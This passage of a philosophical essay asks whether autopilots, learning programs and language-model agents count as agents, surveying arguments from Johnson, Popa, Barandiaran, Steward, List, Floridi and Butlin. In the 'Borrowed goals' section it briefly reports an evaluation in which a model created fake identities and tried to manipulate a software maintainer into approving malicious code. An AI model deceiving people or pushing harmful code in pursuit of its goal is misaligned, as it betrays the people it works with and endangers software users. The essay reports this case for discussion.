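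Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, replies that this argument presupposes a libertarian view of free will. Libertarians hold that people are free, and that they wouldn't be if earlier events and the laws of nature determined everything they do. Many philosophers reject this view, including compatibilists, who think a person can be free in a determined world. Tollon mentions less demanding accounts of autonomy, such as governing oneself, or acting on one's aims without coercion or manipulation. If one of those is right, the autopilot isn't disqualified just because a control law determines what it does.

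The story of John and Jack doesn't settle the matter in Johnson's favour. A compatibilist can say that the two men must differ in some way she has left out; perhaps Jack is more afraid of prison. If they really are alike in every respect up to the moment of the shot, it is hard to see why the shooting was up to John and not just his bad luck.

Unpredictability alone doesn't make an artefact free. An engineer could make an autopilot's altitude hold ignore one reading in every hundred, chosen at random. Two such units could behave differently in identical conditions, but neither would be any freer than before. Johnson allows that some computers, such as those running neural networks, may be non-deterministic and so "free" in some sense, but she answers that nobody can know whether their freedom is like a human being's. That may be true, but it supports only the conclusion that nobody could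 tell whether a computer is a moral agent, not her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

Tollon's reply removes one obstacle to calling the autopilot an agent, but others remain. A system that keeps commanding a climb while its crossed controls take it towards the ground isn't governing itself in any impressive way. The claim that computers have no mental states also doesn't depend on free will. Johnson supports it mainly by saying that calling a computer's states mental uses the word in an extended sense, which is close to Searle's view that a lawn described as thirsty has only "as-if" intentionality.

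### Borrowed goals

As in her work with Powers, Johnson credits artefacts, unlike stones, with a kind of intentionality, and she says their designers put it there. One of her examples is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns better ways of getting in. Even when the designer no longer knows exactly what the program does, she says, it is learning as people programmed it to.

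Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), develops this dependence on people into an argument about goals:

- An agent in the full sense, such as an adult human being, pursues its own goals.
- The goals of an AI system come from the people behind it, and any goals it sets for itself are sub-goals that serve theirs.
- Therefore, an AI system is not an agent in the full sense.

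Popa grants AI systems "minimal agency" because they behave as if they were following goals. Her main example is a program that monitors people's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the user to seek help. The program may have learned on its own which messages are warning signs, but its designers decided that it should encourage people to get help.

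Altitude hold fits her description well. The pilot chooses an altitude of 5,000 feet. The outer layer of the control law then gives the inner layer a target of its own, a climb of 1,000 feet per minute. Nobody chose that rate, but it matters only because it brings the aircraft nearer to the altitude the pilot chose.

The sub-goals of more capable systems can depend on human goals and still conflict with them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a test of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that was unreleased at the time. While pursuing its assigned goal, the model created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The deception may have served the assigned goal, but it doesn't follow that the people who assigned the goal wanted the model to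 deceive anyone.

A more general difficulty is that human goals have outside origins too. Evolution, for example, gave people their appetite for sugar. If a goal can't be someone's own because something else produced it, people have hardly any goals of their own. Popa can answer that evolution isn't a person and has no purposes. When biologists say that a trait is "for" something, they can explain this by natural selection without mentioning a designer, whereas an AI system's designers had purposes in mind.

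This answer works for evolution but not for breeding or upbringing. Sheepdogs want to herd sheep partly because generations of shepherds, who had their own purposes, bred from the dogs that herded best. A girl may love the violin because her parents were determined to raise a musician. Yet the dog's urge and the girl's love are still their own. Popa contrasts designed goals with those that come from nature and nurture, but nurture often includes other people's plans.

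Her discussion of synthetic life raises the same problem. She says that if scientists made organisms that could reproduce, the aims of the research project would explain how the organisms behave and why their offspring exist. Suppose a laboratory builds a bacterium that matches a wild one molecule for molecule. Both need sugar to survive and swim towards it by the same mechanism. It would be strange if only the wild one were seeking food for itself. The laboratory's aims explain why the copy exists, but they don't seem to determine whose goal it is pursuing.

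The question "Whose goal is it?" is also ambiguous. Suppose a general orders a soldier to hold a bridge. The general chose the goal and the country benefits, but the soldier is the one who intends to hold the bridge. On the standard account, her intention is enough to make what she does there an action.

The soldier, the girl and the dog have other wants that can compete with the one they were given, and the autopilot doesn't. The soldier may decide that the bridge isn't worth her life, the girl may give up the violin at fifteen, and the dog will stop herding if it is badly hurt. Altitude hold has one target and nothing that could count, for it, as a reason to give that target up. This seems a better reason than Popa's for denying that the goal is the autopilot's own. But it concerns what the system is like now, so it wouldn't rule out that a machine with many competing goals has goals of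 its own, even if people built it.

### Keeping oneself in existence

A different tradition, with roots in biology, looks for the source of goals in the way living things maintain themselves. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), reviewed definitions of agency from robotics and artificial intelligence. They concluded that these definitions share the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They turn each part of this idea into a strict condition, and the conditions yield an argument against ordinary artefacts:

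- An agent defines its own boundary, is an active source of its interaction with its environment, and follows norms that arise from its own organisation.
- People decide where an artefact begins and ends, and what it ought to do.
- Therefore, an artefact of this kind is not an agent.

The condition about boundaries is called individuality. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If agents were like that, each would need another agent to mark it off from its surroundings, and that agent would need another. A living cell avoids this regress by producing the membrane that separates it from everything else. This may answer Abel and colleagues' argument that somebody always has to choose where an agent ends. Altitude hold does not avoid the regress, because nothing it does determines whether the servos are part of it.

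The condition about being an active source, interactional asymmetry, turns out to be hard to define. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it. They then consider statistical influence, but a diver and someone who falls off the same cliff move in much the same way on the way down. Their own proposal, slightly simplified, uses three equations, in which *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment:

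rate of change of *S* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

rate of change of *E* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

change in *p* = *H*(*S*)

The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each affect the other. The quantity *p* stands for some of the conditions under which they do so. In the third equation, which applies only at certain times, the system changes those conditions. For example, a diver standing on a cliff interacts with solid rock. When she pushes off, she changes the conditions to those of free fall, and gravity pulls her down. Altitude hold arguably meets this requirement, because by moving the elevator it changes how the air acts on the aircraft.

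The normativity condition distinguishes an action from a tremor. The shaking of someone with Parkinson's disease comes from her own body, but it neither follows nor violates any norm of hers. A bacterium can fail to find food, but a planet can't fail to obey the laws of physics. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to the first five cases in this table, and the last row extends them to altitude hold.

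| Case | Defines its own boundary? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits it | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
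| Altitude hold | No | Arguably | No | No |

Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because habits or social processes might sustain themselves much as living things do. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) extends the same approach from protocells, which are very simple self-maintaining systems, to human autonomy.

### Why self-maintenance should matter

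Self-maintenance explains how something can go well or badly for the system itself. If altitude hold settles at 4,000 feet instead of 5,000, it has failed by the pilot's standard, but the autopilot is no worse off. A bacterium that can't find food will fall apart, so it has to do certain things to continue existing, whatever any observer wants from it. This account is clearer than Popa's about what makes a goal a system's own, and it also gives the right result for the laboratory's copy of the bacterium.

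It is less clear that an agent must maintain itself. A hunger striker acts, though what she does harms her body. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that she is maintaining something else, such as her identity as a member of a movement, since they explicitly allow for norms that come from psychological or cultural life. But if a "self" can be a habit or a public role, almost any lasting commitment maintains one, and requiring self-maintenance rules out much less than it seemed to.

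Imaginary beings are also a problem for the self-maintenance requirement. The Greek gods can't die, yet nobody finds it incoherent that Zeus throws a thunderbolt in anger. Saying that he is maintaining his pride would again stretch the idea of self-maintenance. The biological account could be right about how goals first appeared in nature but wrong about what every possible agent needs.

The full definition may also be too broad. It describes an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and keeps at least one other going, so that any of them would run down alone. The network must also regulate its exchanges with the environment in ways that help maintain it. An idling diesel engine seems to qualify, though hardly anyone would call it an agent. Burning fuel turns the crankshaft, which drives the fuel pump and compresses the next charge of air until it is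 hot enough to ignite more fuel. When the engine slows, a governor supplies extra fuel, which stops it from stalling.

Barandiaran and colleagues give a possible answer in a footnote, saying that the regulation must emerge from the whole system and not from a part that follows a fixed norm. That would exclude both the governor and altitude hold. They admit that the requirement is hard to spell out. A bacterium also steers with a specialised mechanism, though its metabolism affects how the mechanism works. So the difference between the bacterium and the engine may be how closely the regulation is tied to the rest of the system.

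### The verdict on language models

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to large language models and conclude that these models are not autonomous agents. They call such a model a "library-that-talks". A model fails the individuality condition because its activity neither produces nor directly affects it. It fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the asymmetry condition because it responds to prompts and doesn't start or sustain the exchange itself.

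Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict that language models are not agents depends on the biological account of agency. They acknowledge that someone who thinks of the mind as a system that draws inferences from representations of the world can comfortably count language models as agents. Because their verdict is based on how the models are organised, better performance on difficult tasks alone wouldn't refute it.

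Changes in how people use the models are more relevant. Developers have connected them to external memories, planning procedures and other software. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes instead. If a model writes notes that guide what it does next, its activity affects the larger system of model and notes, which weakens one of their reasons for denying it individuality. But the notes don't keep the computers running, and the system doesn't have to do anything to avoid falling apart.

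Popa uses the same 2009 paper, *Defining Agency*, to reach a more generous verdict on AI systems. She relies on its general description of a system that acts "according to a certain goal or norm", and allows designers to supply the norm. The stricter condition requires the system to generate the norm itself. Anyone who cites the paper to show that a program is or isn't an agent therefore has to say which of the two they mean.

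### Consciousness and accountability

The philosopher Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that consciousness is necessary for moral agency. Like Brey, he distinguishes moral agency from agency as such, and he allows that a highly sophisticated computer could be an artificial agent if it met the criteria. His argument about moral agency, applied to the autopilot, is as follows:

- A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong.
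- Both abilities presuppose consciousness.
- The autopilot isn't conscious.
- Therefore, the autopilot is not a moral agent.

On Himma's account, knowing right from wrong requires having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as not harming people, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly. Altitude hold can do none of this, so it would fail even if consciousness were unnecessary. The premise about consciousness matters more for a program that can discuss moral principles fluently. Himma defends the premise by saying that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel something like pride or shame.

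Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, objects that any requirement of inner states faces the problem of other minds, since nobody can directly observe what another being experiences. But a being can have inner states even when it is hard to check whether it does. Nobody can now find out whether a Roman emperor privately regretted an order, but he either did or didn't. People also have decent evidence that other people are conscious, because other people have similar bodies and brains and behave in similar ways, but very little of that evidence applies to an autopilot.

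Himma's claim about praise and punishment is easier to question. Some people apparently feel no shame, yet others still blame them. He could answer that these people are conscious and could at least suffer from a punishment. But people also often blame companies, which have no feelings of their own.

### The power to refrain

Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), defends a condition on agency in general. She thinks that many animals meet it, so it doesn't depend on moral understanding. In outline, and applied to the autopilot, the argument is as follows:

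- An agent settles whether certain movements of its body happen, which means that it has the power to make them and the power to refrain.
- Nothing can settle a matter that earlier events have already settled.
- The target, the reading and the control law settle what a working autopilot commands.
- Therefore, the autopilot settles nothing and is not an agent.

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) reports a similar view from the scientist Howard Pattee, who held that action requires a choice between alternatives, and that without one there is only a sequence of states that follow one another by law.

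Refraining from an action requires the power to perform it. According to Steward, a cat at a mousehole can really pounce or hold back. Many autopilots disconnect themselves when they detect certain faults, but such an autopilot stops steering because another rule applies, and it had no power to continue or to stop a moment earlier.

A compatibilist can accept that agents need to be able to refrain and still reject the premise about earlier events. On this view, the cat could have held back because it would have done so if a dog had appeared, even if the past made everything that happened inevitable. But altitude hold passes a weak version of this test, as it passed McCarthy's, because a different target would have produced a different command. The compatibilist therefore has to say more about the range of circumstances an agent must respond to.

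A more serious problem for Steward's position is that it implies no cat has ever stalked a bird if the world is deterministic. If physicists discovered that it is, most people would probably go on saying that cats stalk birds, which suggests that their idea of action doesn't depend on an open future.

### Companies as agents

Group agents are the main counterexample to the idea that only organisms can act. According to Fourie, the philosopher Christian List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, others that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both. List argues that suitably organised companies, courts and states really are agents, since social scientists describe them as pursuing goals and couldn't otherwise make sense of what they do.

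A company's decision can differ from what most of its decision-makers think. For example, three directors might have to decide whether to approve a new autopilot, and agree that they should approve it only if the sensor is reliable and the control law is safe.

| | Is the sensor reliable? | Is the control law safe? | Should the company approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
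| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rules require a vote on each of the first two questions, and approval if both pass, it will approve the autopilot even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Philip Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's attitudes aren't just a summary of its members' attitudes. Peter French had earlier argued, as Fourie explains, that a company's organisational chart and decision rules turn individuals' acts and intentions into a company decision.

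Manuel Velasquez objected that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that the company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. The example doesn't refute him, because people wrote the rule and cast all the votes. But it shows that predicting the company's decision requires knowing the rule as well as the directors' opinions.

Companies are a possible counterexample to several of the arguments against artefacts. A company isn't an organism, has no consciousness of its own, and was given its purpose by its founders. If it is still an agent, then none of these facts can disqualify an autopilot. Yet every ordinary company contains conscious organisms. Tomczyk argues that groups can meet the three conditions in *Defining Agency* without being alive, but only because of their living members. Companies therefore show that an agent needn't be an organism, but not that an agent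 could exist without any organisms in it.

Suppose the company in the example replaces its directors, one at a time, with programs that answer the same two questions and vote under the same rule. If the decision structure made the company an agent, as French thought, it is still an agent after the last director leaves. If Velasquez is right that the directors acted and the company never did, nobody in the boardroom acts once they are gone.

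The autopilot also seems to be an agent under List's definition, because it has an estimated altitude, a target altitude and a way of acting on the difference. List might accept this, since Fourie reports that List thinks agency can exist in biological, social and electronic "hardware". Anyone who finds it absurd would have to require more than a stored number for a system to represent something or want it to be different, and then check that companies still count as agents.

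### What would count as evidence

List's definition requires the least evidence. By that definition, an engineer who finds states that function as representations and motivations has found an agent, perhaps a very simple one.

To meet the biological account's standard, an artefact would have to keep its processes going through its own activity, and its regulation would have to depend on the condition of the whole system. A robot that returns to its charger when the battery falls to 20% doesn't meet this standard, because a designer chose the figure and the robot does nothing else to maintain itself. Tomczyk suggests that an artificial system that did meet it would work just like a living organism without being alive in the biological sense.

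Popa's argument requires a system to adopt a goal that doesn't serve its designers' goals. She cites a 2019 review which found that most approaches to machine autonomy hadn't shown that they could identify goals for themselves. Even a clear departure from the designers' goals could be hard to interpret. If an autopilot set to 5,000 feet held 7,000 instead, an engineer would suspect a corrupted memory. If it also found new ways to stay at 7,000 whenever the pilot tried to descend, a goal of its own would be a more plausible explanation.

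Steward's condition is easier to investigate in software than in animals. Engineers can often restore a program's complete state and run it again, whereas nobody can return a cat to exactly the state it was in before it pounced. If the program does the same thing every time, it shows no sign of a power to do otherwise. If its behaviour varies, engineers can look for the source, which in most programs will be a random-number generator or a difference in timing. Only variation that came from the program as a whole, rather than from a source like these, would begin to look like a power to act or refrain.

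Himma's argument requires evidence of consciousness. A program that prints "I am ashamed" provides very little, especially if it learned the sentence from people. Better evidence would probably have to come from a well-supported theory of which physical systems are conscious, and there is no agreed theory. On Johnson's argument, however, if nobody can know whether a machine's freedom is like a person's, then no evidence could show whether the machine has an intending to act.

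## Whether the autonomy of software differs in kind

Most arguments against counting artefacts as agents apply equally to a thermostat that works by a bending metal strip and to one that runs a program. Yet people who would never call the metal strip an agent sometimes hesitate to say the same of the program. They may point out that software runs by itself, that it can change how it works, or that some software learns and plans.

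### Running without control

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it runs without immediate human control. This operational autonomy comes in degrees, and a spacecraft has much more of it than a kettle that switches itself off. Moral philosophers use the same word for the capacity to choose freely and for reasons, which is the traditional basis for responsibility. In their chapter of the Kroes and Verbeek collection, Johnson and Noorman explain that this moral autonomy matters to ethics because it makes sense to tell someone what she ought to do only if she can choose to do it. A machine could have a high degree of operational autonomy and still lack this capacity to choose.

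Operational autonomy doesn't require software. A float valve refills a toilet cistern with nobody watching, and early autopilots kept aircraft level using gyroscopes and no program. If software is special here, it must be because it runs by itself more completely than these devices do.

Johnson and Noorman doubt that anything runs by itself in the way people imagine. Johnson's refrigerator needs the power company, the electrician who wired her house, the shops that stock chilled food and the lorries that bring it. Johnson herself has to put the food in and shut the door. The refrigerator is also a collection of artefacts, such as a motor, vents and shelves. People treat the box alone as the thing that keeps food cold because it is convenient to name something they can buy, move and point at.

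Johnson and Noorman apply the same reasoning to the autopilot. Most autopilots take control when a pilot flips a switch, but engineers could build one that takes over on a signal from elsewhere in the aircraft or from people on the ground. In each case, anyone who calls the autopilot an agent is singling out one part of a sociotechnical system. Johnson and Noorman accept that there can be good reasons to do this, for instance to study what the autopilot contributes, but they worry that people will then overlook the rest of the system.

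They take this worry from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines. Suchman holds that the boundary between people and machines comes from how people talk and can always be redrawn. She uses the word "offstage" for the human work without which machines do nothing. For the autopilot, that includes mechanics keeping its pressure ports clear. Learning programs depend on offstage work too. People label the pictures from which an image classifier learns and rate the answers that developers use to improve a chatbot. Someone who sees only the finished program can easily credit it with this work.

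Human pilots also need the system. A pilot can't fly without an aircraft, fuel, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and she couldn't have learned to fly without instructors. If depending on other people's work disqualified the autopilot from being an agent, it would disqualify her too. Without the system, a pilot can still sue the airline, retrain as a teacher or cook dinner, while an autopilot removed from its aircraft does nothing. This is a big difference, but it concerns how many things each can do, and software that works in many settings would reduce it.

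Tollon takes another objection from Richard Alterman, who questions the usual division of a system's life into a "getting ready" stage, when people prepare it, and a "running" stage, when it works alone. When a running system hits an error, people take it back, fix it and restart it. Its eventual competence therefore comes from both stages, and much of the credit belongs to its developers. Tollon concludes that "autonomous" doesn't accurately describe AI systems at the level of their design.

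That conclusion seems too strong. A ship that returns to port for repairs still crosses the ocean between repairs, and an altitude hold still works between visits to the workshop. Alterman's point is better read as a warning about where the competence came from. It also helps identify something a fixed control law lacks, which is the ability to get ready while it runs. A program that selects news stories does this when it revises its choices after every click, without being taken back to the workshop.

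### Agency at a level of abstraction

The ability to change in use is one of three criteria for agency that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J.W. Sanders proposed (Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*):

- **Interactivity.** The system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy.** The system can change its state without a direct stimulus from outside. This is a technical version of operational autonomy and doesn't involve free choice.
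- **Adaptability.** The system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

A system meets or fails these criteria only at a given level of abstraction. In his chapter of the Kroes and Verbeek collection, Floridi explains the idea with an overheard conversation. Anne, a collector, says something has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, says its engine isn't the original. Carole, an economist, says its spare parts are expensive. They are probably discussing a car, and each is interested in different facts about it, which Floridi calls observables. More precisely, an observable is a variable with a stated range of values and a stated feature of the system that it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

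Whether a refrigerator counts as autonomous can depend on the level at which it is described. Suppose an observer records only whether the compressor is on. When it starts, nothing in her records explains why. At this level the refrigerator changes state without a stimulus, so it is autonomous. If she also records the temperature of the air inside, she can see that the compressor starts whenever the air warms to a certain point. At this more detailed level the change is a response to a stimulus, so the refrigerator is no longer autonomous, although the refrigerator itself is the same. Floridi accepts results like this, saying that a change of state may be internal at one level and external at a more detailed one.

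Floridi denies that this makes every answer as good as any other, because people can rank levels by how informative, coherent and explanatory they are. By that standard, the observer's second set of records is better than her first because it lets her predict when the compressor will start. But more detail would also help explain what people do, and with enough of it every human action might look like a response to something. Floridi prevents this by requiring a level at which human beings count as agents. That requirement is sensible, but it means he has decided that people are agents before choosing the level. The method can then show which other things resemble people in the chosen respects, but not that those respects are the ones that matter.

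### A learner made of matchboxes

Floridi and Sanders also discuss a system that learns to play noughts and crosses. Floridi presents it as an agent at one level and not at another. The example goes back to Donald Michie, who showed in 1961 that such a learner doesn't need a computer. He used about 300 matchboxes, one for each position the machine could face. Each box contained coloured beads, and each colour stood for a move. An operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and played that move. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used in a win or removed beads from those used in a loss.

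Suppose a box contains four red beads and four blue ones, so each move has a probability of 50%. The operator draws red, the machine wins, and she adds three red beads. The probability of red is now about 64%. The next time she reaches this box she draws blue, the machine loses, and she throws the blue bead away. The probability of red rises to 70%. Over many games, the moves that lead to defeat become rare.

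Someone who watches a single game sees a player that responds to its opponent but doesn't learn. Someone who watches a hundred games sees its play improve with experience, so at this level it is adaptable. Someone who can look inside the boxes sees that the numbers of beads change, but the instructions for drawing, adding and removing them never do. To judge whether the machine is adaptable, she has to decide whether the numbers belong to the rule or just to the machine's state, as with the altitude hold that adjusts its own multiplier.

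A program that played noughts and crosses by the same method would get the same verdicts as the matchboxes. On these criteria, the verdict depends on whether a system learns, not on whether it is software. The matchboxes need an operator, whereas the program runs alone, but the operator only follows instructions. She doesn't need to understand the game or even know that it is one, and a motor could in principle replace her.

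Computers make far more learning practical. A program can play thousands of games in the time an operator takes to sort the beads, and it can learn tasks with far too many situations to give each one a box. These advantages explain why nearly all artefacts that learn are programs, but they are differences in speed and scale, not in kind.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi and Sanders also argue that artificial agents can be moral agents without having free will, mental states or responsibility. They define an agent as morally good if all its actions respect some threshold on the observables, and evil if any action violates it.

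According to Tollon, Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller object that this reduces morality to function. They distinguish scientific models, which have to match the world, from operational models, which only have to achieve a result. A trading program is an operational model because it has to make money within certain limits but doesn't have to reach its decisions as a human broker would. They conclude that performing the same function as a person isn't enough to make a system a moral agent.

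The objection doesn't affect the three criteria for agency, since Floridi and Sanders never claim that an agent has to think as people do. It is stronger against the idea of a moral threshold. If an autopilot never takes an aircraft below a safe height, calling the autopilot "morally good" seems to add nothing to calling it safe. One can also use the method of levels of abstraction without accepting Floridi and Sanders's conclusions. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008) uses it to show how computers differ from human moral agents.

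In 2023, Floridi applied the idea of mindless agency to language models. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* quotes him as writing that people had "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". Floridi regards this as a new form of agency, but it is hard to see what is new about it. If a thermostat acts, successful action without intelligence is at least as old as the thermostat. If a thermostat doesn't act, acting must take more than getting the right result, and Floridi would have to show that language models have whatever else it takes.

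Van Lier replies that a language model needs a user to produce a meaningful text. The user has to choose a good prompt, check the result and correct it, all of which takes understanding. She borrows an idea from the philosopher Sven Nyholm and describes the user and the model as a collaborative agent in which the user supervises the model. This agent has intelligence because one of its parts is a person.

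This was a fair description of how people used chatbots in 2023, but it is less accurate when someone gives a system one instruction and looks at the result an hour later. It also concerns the intelligence of the pair, while Floridi's claim was about the model. A person using a pocket calculator is intelligent too, but that doesn't make the calculator intelligent. Van Lier agrees that the model can generate text without understanding it.

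Her other criticism is that Floridi and Sanders call anything that affects its surroundings an agent. She quotes their remark that, on one definition, there is no difference between a man called Jan and an earthquake. This is unfair. In Floridi's chapter, the remark is about a very coarse level of abstraction, which he immediately rejects because earthquakes can hardly count as agents, and the three criteria are there to exclude them.

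Van Lier prefers Steward's idea that an agent is something that things can be "up to". She takes this to mean that an agent behaves in stable patterns, shaped by its nature, history and surroundings, but can always depart from them. She considers a "self-driving laboratory", in which a program forms hypotheses and directs a robot to test them. The program does work that only scientists used to do, but within a narrow range that people have set up in advance. Van Lier leaves open whether this is autonomy or just automation at a higher level. Her definition doesn't settle the question, since an autopilot that randomly ignores one reading in a hundred also has stable patterns and occasional departures.

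### Behaviour that learning explains

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered a more informative way to distinguish a thermostat from an agent. On his account, action is behaviour that thought governs, and this requires the system to have learned it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states the conditions as follows:

1. Some internal state of the system goes with a feature of its environment.
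2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with that feature.

A bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in front of the bird. The bird pecks at a pellet, finds it tasty, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. For Dretske, the state has then become something like the belief that there is a red pellet there, and it causes the pecking because of what it indicates. In a thermostat, a state that occurs when it is cold also turns on the heat, but the thermostat didn't learn that connection, because an engineer built it in.

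Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or a designer set up the connection. One answer is that if it didn't matter, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Butlin admits that this answer is unsatisfying and suggests that agents may need some independence from what their designers knew. The fixed altitude hold has no such independence, because it responds appropriately only as a result of what its engineers knew.

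Dretske thought that his account ruled out artificial intelligence, because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Machine learning shows that he was mistaken, since people build a program that learns, and much of what it then does depends on its training data.

Butlin objects that the conditions are too broad. His example is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category. It then receives the correct label and adjusts its internal numbers to do better. Certain patterns of activity inside it come to correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learns to answer "panda" because of that correlation. So it meets all three conditions. But Butlin thinks it would be odd to call it an agent, because it doesn't pursue any goal. It just performs the function of labelling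 pictures, much as a heart performs the function of pumping blood.

### Learning from consequences

AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, in which the feedback includes the correct answer and the program's answer does not affect what it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, which is just a number, and the program's actions affect the situation it faces next. To do well, the program may have to give up a small reward now to reach a situation that offers a larger one.

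A hypothetical flight controller illustrates this kind of learning. The aircraft is flying slowly and needs to climb. If the controller raises the nose at once, it earns a reward of 1 for a brief climb, but the aircraft then stalls, ending the rewards. If it adds power first, it earns nothing immediately, but the aircraft speeds up and can then climb properly. The controller has already learned to expect a total reward of 10 once the aircraft is flying faster.

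A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q* of the total reward to expect after each action. After trying an action, the program calculates

error = *R* + *γ* × *Q*(best next action) − *Q*(action just taken)

where *R* is the reward it has just received and *γ* is a discount for later rewards, here 0.9. Suppose its estimate for adding power is 0. The error is then

0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9

If the program corrects half of the error each time, its estimate rises to 4.5, then 6.75, and approaches 9. Raising the nose at once is worth only 1, so the controller will learn to add power first, although this earns no reward of its own.

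Butlin counts a system as an agent if at least some of its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and so helps the system do well over a whole episode. The flight controller meets this criterion, but AlexNet doesn't, because labelling one picture well never helps it with the next.

The news program could be an agent or not, depending on what it learns. If it learns only which article a reader is most likely to click now, and treats each choice as separate, it resembles a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin says such programs aren't generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. But if the program learns that showing a certain article today makes the reader more likely to return tomorrow, it is choosing articles for their later effects. The two kinds of program could look the same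 to a reader.

Engineers often stop a system from learning once it performs well enough. Butlin says that the system remains an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does. It fails Floridi and Sanders's criteria, because it is no longer adaptable. Suppose that engineers record everything this system does and use supervised learning to train a copy that behaves identically. According to Butlin, the copy isn't an agent, because its training never took account of the consequences of its own actions. Consequences influenced it only through data recorded from the original system.

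The distinction helps explain why each controller adds power before climbing, but someone flying with one of them gains nothing from knowing which it is. If the two contained the same numbers, the verdict would be as strange as saying that a laboratory's perfect copy of a bacterium isn't looking for food. Butlin accepts this kind of consequence, agreeing that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

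He also denies that a program is an agent if it plans with a model of the world that its programmers supplied. This is more doubtful, because a visitor who finds her way across a city with somebody else's map is still deciding where to go. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in *Mind & Language*, offers a criterion that suits planners better. It holds that the essential property of an agent is that it can model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The chess computers that Dennett discussed in 1971 did something like this when they compared the results of possible moves, without having learned how. Q-learning, by contrast, can produce good choices without a model of what each action leads to.

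### Agents built on language models

Language models complicate all these criteria. Butlin concluded in 2022 that a model trained only to predict the next word of a text isn't an agent. During training, its predictions don't affect what it sees next, so it can't learn to choose a word for the sake of what will follow. But he noted that when people use such a model, each word it produces becomes part of its input, and that some developers had also trained such models by reinforcement learning.

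By 2026, developers had built systems around these models that do more than produce text. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, describes systems that read instructions, call on other software, revise their plans and continue until the task seems complete. For example, a shopkeeper asks one to find out why her website rejects some orders. It reads the error records, suspects a badly written date, changes a line of code and runs a test. When the test fails, it restores the line and looks elsewhere, which the altitude hold with a jammed elevator cannot do.

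Whether the system meets Butlin's criterion depends on how it came to behave this way. If developers trained it on whole tasks and rewarded it for the final result, it could learn to run a test because of what the test would reveal, and it would then qualify. If it only learned to imitate records of programmers at work, it would be in the same position as the copied flight controller. Butlin also mentions that a model that has learned to predict the consequences of its outputs could act for the sake of later effects if it could also judge which consequences were better and use both abilities to choose. The shopkeeper couldn't tell which of these applied by watching the system repair her website.

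Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) are more confident, concluding in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* that systems based on large models arguably show the highest level of agency so far. They combine Floridi and Sanders's three criteria with the idea that an agent's behaviour follows goals. They count these systems as adaptable partly because of continued training, but developers usually do that training between uses, as in Alterman's cycle. During the repair of the website, the model's parameters would normally stay fixed, and only the text it is working from would grow. As with the matchboxes, the question is whether the failed test changed the system's rule or just its state.

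Ferreira points to another kind of limitation, which is that most of these systems start work only when triggered from outside, for example by a request or a schedule. They are good at working out how to do a task, but they don't decide whether anything needs doing or whether it would be better to wait. Ferreira also warns against assuming that a model with memory, tools and a planner must be an agent, since it could have all of these and still fail to identify when a stored fact matters. These are useful points about design, but needing a request doesn't show that a system isn't an agent, since a plumber who comes only when called is still an agent. Ferreira seems to agree, because a system that acts only when told can still meet the paper's minimum conditions for agency.

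The length of the tasks a system completes is weaker evidence of agency than it might seem. A program that translated a long encyclopedia one sentence at a time might do in an hour what would take a person years, without choosing any sentence for the sake of a later one. A rat that presses a lever to get food acts for a result, though it finishes in a second or two. Task length measures capability, and although long tasks often require planning and recovery from mistakes, it is better to look for those directly.

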